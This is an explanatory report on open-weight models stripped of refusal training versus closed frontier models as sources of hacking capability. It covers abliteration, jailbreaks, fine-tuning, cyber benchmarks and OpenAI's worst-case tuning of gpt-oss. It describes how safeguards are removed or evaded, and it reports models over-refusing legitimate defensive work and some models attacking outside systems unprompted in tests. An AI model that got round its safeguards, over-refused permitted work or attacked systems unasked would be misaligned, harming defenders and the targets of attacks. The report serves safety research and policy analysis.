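# Open-weight AI models without safety training and the closed frontier as sources of offensive cyber capability

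## Open weights, safety training and offensive cyber work

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Both kinds can now do part of the work of breaking into computer systems, including finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The most capable models have so far been closed, and their developers limit who may use them and for what. But users of open-weight models can remove the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests, then run them where nobody is monitoring their use. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which kind is the larger source of misuse.

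### Weights and where they run

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine which output follows from which input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a model open-weight if the public can download those numbers. They reserve "open source" for models that also come with the other essential parts, such as source code and training data, on terms that let people use and change them freely. Most models that people casually call open source are only open-weight, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. (Their framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models itself.)

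A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer sees both the user's request and the model's reply and can add checks at any point along the way. When someone downloads a model, it runs on their own machines and the whole exchange happens there. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he explains, while others let you take it home.

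Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish running an open model on one's own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud machines, and through a company that specialises in hosting models. The specialised host knows which model it is serving, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it, whereas nobody outside can see how a model is used on private hardware.

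Anyone can download the largest open models, but running them takes a lot of computing power and skill, and fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of examples) takes more. Tse and colleagues conclude that, at the frontier, the risk from modified models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they also point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

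### The layers of protection

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates safeguards inside the model from safeguards in the system around it. The main safeguard inside the model is refusal training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and of requests it should decline, then refine its behaviour with feedback from people or another AI system. The Forum acknowledges that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, can sometimes reach that ability without changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by retraining the model or by editing the weights directly, which practitioners call abliteration.

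The system-level safeguards sit between the user and the model. Classifiers, which are often smaller language models, screen requests and replies and block suspicious ones. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns over time, such as requests for increasingly specific exploit techniques, which can lead to a ban. Vetted access limits a model to selected users. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to chosen organisations for defensive work. If these safeguards fail, a developer can withdraw a hosted model.

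| Layer | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps some dangerous material out of what the model learns | Remains, though a user can supply the missing material |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Comes with the download, but the user can remove it |
| Classifiers | Block suspicious requests and replies | Present only if whoever runs the model adds them |
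| Monitoring | Reveals misuse across many requests | Absent on private machines |
| Account bans | Cut off a known abuser | There is no account to ban |
| Vetted access | Limits use to selected people | Possible before release, over afterwards |
| Withdrawal | Ends or changes everyone's access | Impossible, since copies remain |

Microsoft and NVIDIA write in joint guidance, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" after release. The word "universally" matters because a bank that runs an open model can put its own classifiers and logging around it, while an attacker has no reason to.

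The remaining protections are those inside the weights. Of these, training-data filtering looks more durable than refusal training because, as Tse and colleagues argue, nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber material from two phases of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the company's own figures for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, where an unfiltered test version scored 90.5% and the released model scored 81.0%. Filtering therefore reduced the ability, but only by about a tenth on that test. Moonshot deliberately kept general coding skill, and much offensive work is coding. Users can also supply the missing knowledge to a filtered model through search or documents.

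Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Forum notes that attackers can break a malicious request into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts, and that people can fake the credentials that vetting relies on. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can override refusals much as fine-tuning a downloaded model does. Cyber work is hard to police because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack, and it turned to open models instead.

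### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of steps, called the "kill chain". It usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what machines and software the target has. The attacker then gets in, which may take only a stolen password or a deceived employee and no software flaw. The tests in this field concentrate on the technical route, which runs roughly as follows.

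1. **Finding a vulnerability.** This is a flaw in software that someone could use to cause harm. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. An N-day is one that somebody has already disclosed or patched but that is still open on machines whose owners haven't updated. The patch often gives the flaw away, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed is the patch gap.
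2. **Building an exploit.** An exploit is code that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. This is harder than it may sound. An input that crashes a program proves that the flaw is there, but a crash gives the attacker nothing to steer with. They still have to read and write memory they shouldn't be able to touch, get past defences and make the program run their own instructions.
3. **Entering the network.** The attacker uses the exploit on a machine within reach and gets a foothold.
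4. **Moving through it.** From there they steal credentials, gain higher privileges and reach machines that have no direct connection to the outside.
5. **Taking data.** They copy out what they came for. Some attackers encrypt or destroy data instead.

A model can be useful to a criminal without carrying out every step of an attack. If a person can do everything except write the exploit, a model that writes exploits is enough. The Forum reports that most AI companies, under their safety policies, therefore watch for models that give a large boost to people with little expertise and for models that carry out a full attack by themselves.

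### What the tests measure

No test covers all of this, and a high score means something different on each.

Isolated tasks check one skill at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 of them to compare open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. They range from 18 tasks that suit a technically minded beginner to 8 that usually require ten or more years in cybersecurity, and they cover skills such as cryptography, web attacks and working out what a compiled program does. Many isolated tasks elsewhere are capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The Forum lists their drawbacks: the model is given an exact target, and solutions to public challenges may have been in its training data.

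*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, using 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. In the main task, the model receives a written description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs the input on both the unpatched and repaired versions, and the attempt succeeds only if the input causes an error in the first and none in the second. Human experts need about five hours to do the same from a public report. However, the task covers only the first step of the chain, and the description makes that step much easier. All the flaws are memory-handling errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Reproduction is still fairly close to discovery, since the agents also found 34 zero-days during the project. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers discovery, reproduction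 and repair, with 920 flaws.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts about where CyberGym ends. It tests models on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and many other programs. Models are given the patch for each bug, so this is N-day work. Progress is scored on 16 markers in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model only has to reach the faulty code. In the next four, it must trigger the bug, gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox (a fenced-off region that limits the damage from bugs), reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally take over the program and run its own code. The grader checks the memory-access steps with fresh random challenges, so a model cannot pass them by claiming success.

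Their results show why the distinction between a crash and an exploit matters. Eight publicly deployed models triggered crashes routinely, but only one, GPT-5.5, ever ran its own code, on a single bug and with OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview did it on 18 of the 41. A test that stopped at the crash would have hidden much of that gap. Even the top tier falls short of a complete attack on a Chrome user, though, because the grader runs V8 by itself, without the further sandbox that the browser puts around it. (A benchmark with a confusingly similar name, *ExploitGym* (2026), hands the model an input that demonstrates a flaw and asks for a working exploit. It includes V8 and the Linux kernel, and scores pass or fail.)

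Cyber ranges test the later stages using simulated networks in which a model has to string many steps together. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps fall into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026), and the goal is to get sensitive data out of a protected database. Nobody defends the network, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that finishes has shown that it can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network. That is a substantial capability, but it doesn't establish that the model could breach a well-defended company. AISI adds that when a model stalls, it's unclear from the score whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

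All these scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget or extra training. This matters most for open models, because an attacker with the weights can keep improving the model for months, whereas a closed model's developer decides how outsiders can use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. AISI did no special tuning of the open models it compared and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

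### Which adds more risk?

Some people see open-weight models without safety training as the main danger because anyone can get one, the model doesn't refuse requests, and no company can see the attack or switch the model off. It doesn't reassure them much that these models are some months behind the frontier, because many real targets are so badly defended that breaking into them doesn't take a frontier model.

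Some people worry more about the newest closed models because these can do things that open models can't yet do, including building exploits against some of the best-protected software in the world. Access controls can fail, and a single failure would let attackers use that ability against defenders who have had no time to prepare.

Both are claims about marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it: name the threat and the attacker, establish the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. In February 2024 they applied these steps to automated vulnerability-hunting and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. That judgment was specific to the time and rested on their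 stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that the balance between them would not shift dramatically as models improved.

Such arguments depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A new open model adds little if a criminal can already get the same help by jailbreaking a closed model, but it adds a good deal if the closed model's developer would have noticed and banned the account. Tse and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both warn that when each release is compared only with the one before it, every increase can look acceptably small while the total keeps growing.

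The question is whether, for a given type of attacker and target, an open-weight model without its refusals adds more expected harm from deliberate misuse than the newest closed system behind its safeguards. Models that attack outside systems unprompted, as some did during tests in the summer of 2026, are a separate problem, though they are evidence of ability. The answer depends on what the model can do, who can get it, whether it complies, whether anyone can see misuse and stop it, and how long defenders have had to prepare. Defenders can prepare while an ability exists only in closed systems, because those with access can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get something comparable without the safeguards.

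By this measure, a weaker model can easily be more dangerous than a stronger one. Suppose a closed model can break into an up-to-date browser, but only a few dozen vetted organisations may use it, under supervision. An open model can exploit only known flaws on unpatched machines, but it will do so for anyone, and there are many such machines. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. But access can't make up for a missing ability, so a free and fully compliant model that never turns the crash into an exploit is no use to an attacker who needs that exploit, however many people download it.

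## Removing refusals from downloadable models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, provides the usual explanation for why refusals are so easy to remove from a downloaded model. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers reads and adds to a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern across that list that can be strong, weak or absent at any moment. In all 13 models, they found a single direction that largely determined whether the model refused.

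They tested this by removing the direction and by adding it. After the removal, the models answered many of the 100 harmful requests in a standard test set, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. Abliteration makes a small permanent edit to the weights, which has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. The edit can spare a model's knowledge because most of that knowledge comes from training before the refusal phase, in a much longer phase on huge amounts of text and code.

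Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction, though this has not made refusals hard to remove in practice. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 groups and found a different direction for each, although the groups shared a common core. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Arditi and colleagues had been cautious about what their direction means, and wrote that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

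### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Jailbreaks also work on closed models. The effort they take varies, and is mostly the time someone spends finding wording that works or the computing time for a program that searches for it. A jailbreak works only while it stays in the conversation, and the developer of a hosted model can learn to recognise it.

Arditi and colleagues studied the internal effects of a jailbreak, a string of odd-looking characters that got a small Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) to comply with harmful requests. The string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, so a harmful request produced much the same internal signal as a harmless one. They tested only one string on one small model, but the result suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal for a single exchange in the same way that abliteration removes it permanently.

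Every copy of an abliterated model inherits the change. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues estimated that abliterating a model with 70 billion parameters costs under $5 in computing. They also tested edited models on 159 harmful requests. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of them, about as many as the unedited model did under a jailbreak method that computes a new string for each request. The edited version of Meta's Llama 2 7B complied with 23% when it ran with Meta's default instructions, which contain explicit safety guidelines. It complied with 80% without those instructions, which anyone running their own copy can leave out.

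Fine-tuning also changes the weights permanently. It takes more work than abliteration, since someone has to collect examples of harmful requests with compliant answers and train the model on them, but it isn't expensive either. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two co-authors removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way for less than $200, on one graphics card. Unlike abliteration, fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, which is why OpenAI used it in the worst-case test of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

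### What removal does to ability

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusals caused almost no loss on ordinary exam-style tests. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. All but two of the edited models stayed within the margin of error on nearly every test. Scores fell consistently on one test, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models decline to discuss.

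But those were short questions, and models that reason at length before answering seem to lose more. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four such models on difficult mathematics, science and logic problems before and after their refusals were removed. With two exceptions, the altered versions did worse, typically by a relative 5–30%. A model that had solved 60 problems out of 100 would solve between 42 and 57. This is probably because the refusal direction overlaps with activity the model uses for other things. The loss matters for offensive cyber work because writing an exploit takes long, careful reasoning.

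Removing refusals can also change unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested two models on financial decisions. The originals never refused in 10,800 trials, so any difference in the altered versions had to be a side effect. Among several such effects, the altered version of Google's Gemma 4 expressed less confidence than the original, while the altered Qwen3 expressed more. These results don't show that an altered model makes a worse hacking agent, since the task was trading. But its behaviour over a long task may differ from the original's in ways that are hard to predict.

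The most useful evidence on coding comes from Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*. They wanted training data for tools that detect security flaws, so they needed models to add SQL injection flaws to safe Python code. These flaws let an attacker slip commands to a database through a login form, for example. They used the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and gave each model the same 70 safe programs three times, both before and after removing its refusals.

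The 14-billion-parameter model refused every request before the edit. Afterwards it added the flaw in 88% of attempts on longer web applications and 97% on short snippets. Someone who tested only the original might have concluded that it couldn't do the task. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 73% of requests on longer applications and 5% on snippets before the edit, and succeeded about 90% of the time on both afterwards.

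The smallest model had hardly ever refused, so there was almost nothing to remove. After the edit, its success rate fell from 32% to 25% on longer programs and from 50% to 48% on snippets, which is within the variation between runs. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment about the flaw, or it changed the wrong part of the program.

Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests without making it more skilled. If a small model can't write a working exploit, it still can't after the edit. The same easy edit helps an attacker more on a better model, because the refusals were blocking access to greater capabilities. How dangerous altered models are therefore depends mainly on how good the underlying open models have become.

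Carleo and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it tested only one kind of flaw in one programming language. Adding a textbook flaw to existing code is much easier than finding or exploiting an unknown one. The 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as the one twice its size, which suggests the task was too easy to reveal a difference in their skill. Even much larger models could lack the skill for real offensive work.

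### How common removal has become

Abliteration used to take some expertise, but free software now automates it. In May 2026 the Financial Times used one such tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (FT report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the FT that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google responded that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own models before launch.

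The FT worked with Alice, a company that sells AI safety services and had published its own test a month earlier. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, describes how Alice used the same tool on six models and gave them 110 dangerous prompts. After removal, the models complied with 96–100% of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron went from refusing everything to refusing nothing, and Orr, who is Alice's co-founder, concludes that stronger safety training gave no protection. (Anthropic later found the same full compliance in GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open model, after removing its restrictions.)

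These tests measure whether a model will comply with a request, and a model can comply with a request for malware by writing code that doesn't work. Only two of Alice's six categories, malware and phishing, involve cyber attacks. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so the FT's ten-minute figure shows how quickly someone can alter a model of that generation but is little evidence of what an attacker could then do with it.

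Several groups have tried to count the altered models on Hugging Face, where most people look for them. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) reports a tenfold rise since 2024, based on NPR's figures. The security vendor ThreatDown counted models whose publishers label them as free of guardrails, as did Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. Two academic studies searched more widely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines the use of such models in cybercrime, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates.

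| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News (NPR) | Models listed as abliterated, spring 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| ThreatDown | Models with labels such as "uncensored", 2026 | Over 6,000, with 22 million downloads in 30 days |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with similar tags, July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored models among more than 700,000, 2025 | 11,598 |
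| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Repositories tied to guardrail removal, September 2026 | 12,360, of which 3,471 held original altered models |

The totals differ because they are based on different definitions. A search by label misses altered models without that label. The largest count includes compressed copies, blends of several models and datasets for harmful training, and fewer than three in ten of its entries are original altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* seems to include models that never had refusals, since its most downloaded entry, at 20 million, is a basic release from the French developer Mistral.

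Weidmann told the FT that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded those models 13 million times. The first of these claims is hard to reconcile with the 3,471 original models that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found across all methods, unless he counts copies or models kept elsewhere.

Publication of altered models appears to have sped up. ThreatDown counted 75 new models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Download figures are harder to interpret because they count downloads rather than people, and a few popular models account for much of the total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000. Some altered models reach people who never visit Hugging Face through other software. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub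 that use or recommend an altered model.

### The case for unrestricted models

Weidmann calls refusal training censorship. He told NPR that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable to ask. He also worries that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful.

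Security testers make the more practical argument that safety-trained models get in the way of legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because people attempting jailbreaks often claim the same thing.

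This is good evidence of a real problem, though it tested only three models, all from 2024, and counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. It is weaker evidence that defenders need altered models, because the open model in the test, Llama 3.3 with its safety training intact, refused only 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many defenders could presumably get most of what they want by switching to an ordinary open model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

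A company that wants to test its defences against an AI attacker needs a model that will carry out attacks on request. In September 2026 SC Media covered a new business that rents out altered models for this purpose. Its co-founder says defenders need to imitate attackers to keep pace with them. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves. The service lets customers add their own guardrails, but it had no robust identity checks at launch, so it couldn't reliably distinguish testers from criminals.

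Carleo and colleagues used abliteration for defensive research and kept their altered models private. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries most about people publishing such models. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone goes much further. Hugging Face has taken down at least one altered model that its maker advertised for offensive hacking, but has left many others up.

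Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. That argument was reasonable when both methods took some skill, but it applies less well now that someone with no skill can download a model with its refusals already removed. Arditi told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that he feels "a bit torn".

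## gpt-oss: OpenAI's worst-case test before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The larger one, in compressed form, fits on a single high-end graphics card. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyber attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

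Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this only describes the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it first. So they tried to turn gpt-oss into what a determined attacker could make of it. Their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, removes the model's refusals and trains it to be better at harmful tasks. The extra training needn't be malicious, since a security company that trains a model to find flaws for its clients also makes it better at finding flaws for a criminal.

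### The attacker and the training

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good software for training models, a way to collect examples of harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is far larger than removing refusals requires because it also covers training the model in new skills.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities, as measured by tests such as a hard science exam.

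For the cyber training, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly from public competitions at high-school and college level, covering cryptography, reverse engineering and web attacks, among other skills. The model worked as an agent, typing commands into a terminal with hacking tools, reading the output and deciding what to do next. It could also browse the web. Solutions to these challenges are easy to find online, so the researchers used o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, to list the sites that carry them. They then blocked those sites and saw no cheating.

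OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model must exploit several weaknesses in an online shop, including an SQL injection flaw and leaked credentials, and move between machines. Even this range is simpler than a real company's network. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on cyber tasks.

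### What the training changed

| Test | Role in the study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High-school challenges | Training | Too easy to say much about risk |
| Collegiate challenges | Training | o3 scored highest, followed by the unaltered gpt-oss |
| Cybench, a public set of challenges | Deciding when to stop training | Not part of the final test |
| Professional challenges | Final test | The altered gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3 |
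| Five cyber ranges | Final test | Every model scored 0% without hints |

The 3-point gap comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The score estimates how often a model would solve a challenge at least once in 12 attempts, so it already allows for an attacker who retries. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of the model, and their numbers don't match the card's exactly. The two documents also seem to conflict on the ranges. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models completed ranges when given hints, while OpenAI states in the card that none did.

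Removing the refusals added nothing to these scores, because the original gpt-oss never refused a cyber task. Even o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. So the study doesn't measure how much refusals would hinder someone with a real target. They could matter a lot, as they did for the largest model that Carleo and colleagues tested.

The extra training didn't help much either. The altered model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because of weak hacking skills. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more practice on hacking challenges didn't fix these problems, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. Browsing hardly helped, since the model didn't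 try it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

OpenAI also tried training the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods improved results by more than four percentage points, and OpenAI judged that none would bring gpt-oss level with o3.

An attacker can also just keep trying. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, Wallace and colleagues model the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

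1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. To illustrate with values that don't come from the study, if *p* is 5%, at least one of twelve attempts would succeed 46% of the time with *α* at 1, but 16% of the time with *α* at 0.5. After fitting the curve to gpt-oss's actual scores, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

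An attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system can't make hundreds of noisy attempts. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker could make that many on their own machines while searching open-source code for flaws. If the model's weights are open, its developer wouldn't see the attempts.

### Did the result justify release?

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had already judged o3 below that level in biology and cyber. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, so by this reasoning it was below High too. In biology, the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, and on most it was level with existing open models or slightly ahead. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss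 did not reach High, even after training with the company's own tools. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of release was small.

The claim that gpt-oss was below High for cyber attacks looks fairly solid as of August 2025. A model that can't finish even an easy simulated intrusion without help is a long way from automating attacks on companies. The comparison with o3 is less solid because every model scored zero on the ranges, which leaves almost only the capture-the-flag challenges to compare them on. The professional challenges were public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and the margins of error on the cyber tests were wide. Wallace and colleagues also point out that their own training data contained no real zero-days.

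It's also hard to know how far below High either model was, because OpenAI hasn't published the threshold. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

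METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent requests fully met. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

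Using High as the test for an open model has a further problem. The threshold concerns severe harm, and Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their operations. A model can be well below that level and still help a less skilled criminal break into a badly defended business. And if Tse and colleagues are right that open models become dangerous at a lower level of capability, being weaker than o3 doesn't by itself show that release was safe.

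The claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open models has a bigger gap, because OpenAI compared them only in biology. The claim may well have been true of hacking too, but Wallace and colleagues had no cyber scores for other open models to support it.

Even where OpenAI did compare open models, the result changed during the study. At first the main comparison was with R1-0528, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and an outside assessor found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had shrunk only because other developers had published stronger models. The next developer can include gpt-oss in the baseline and make the same argument. Wallace and colleagues see this danger, as Tse and colleagues do, and want developers to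 consider a model's absolute capability as well.

OpenAI didn't give the other open models in its comparison any malicious fine-tuning, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

### Was this really the worst case?

A seven-figure budget is more than most criminals could spend, and few have training software as good as OpenAI's, but some governments can spend much more. METR also points out that a start-up could heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and then publish the result. Anyone could download that version without paying for the training, and OpenAI's definition of the attacker left this case out.

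Attackers also have more time than OpenAI did. OpenAI had to finish its tests before the release, while anyone with the weights can keep improving the model for years. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic tools, and they cite earlier work in which agents did better when they could split a task among several helpers. One outside reviewer wanted all the tests to use a stronger setup, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI tried something similar in part of the study but declined to rerun everything, because it expected only limited gains. However, it says in the model card that better elicitation could raise the cyber scores substantially.

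Still, several different methods failed to make gpt-oss much better at hacking. That suggests the main obstacle was its limited general ability to carry out long tasks, which an attacker couldn't easily fix with a few million dollars of extra training. An attacker would gain more by waiting for a better open model. The Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, all from 2026, are much more capable, so the reassuring results for gpt-oss don't carry over to them. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would probably need new methods to keep releases safe.

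### Refusals under a jailbreak

Eight weeks after the release of gpt-oss, the US government published a comparison based on the kind of measure that Wallace and colleagues had found insufficient. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models alongside gpt-oss and three closed American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when they were combined with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

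That is a large difference, but the announcement doesn't give a separate figure for gpt-oss or for hacking requests. The 8% therefore can't show how well gpt-oss alone resisted a jailbreak, and the closed models may have done better or worse than it did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services, so the DeepSeek result, at least, reflects the model's own training and not any filters around it.

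The comparison matters most for people with little skill, who might paste in a known jailbreak but wouldn't retrain a model. For anyone who uses an altered copy, what counts is ability, and here DeepSeek was behind. NIST reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. (The announcement is also openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".)

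### Later releases

Meta did not repeat OpenAI's test for its main open release of 2026, Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, is designed to run on a personal computer, and came out on 10 August, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. Its model card, reproduced in *Muse Glimmer 30B* by Unsloth, a publisher of compressed open models, rates the cyber risk as "moderate or lower (inferred)". Meta inferred this from Muse Spark, the larger model behind its Meta AI assistant, because Spark had received the same rating and Glimmer is broadly weaker. Meta did test Glimmer itself in chemistry and biology, but the card describes no attempt to retrain the model for harm in any field.

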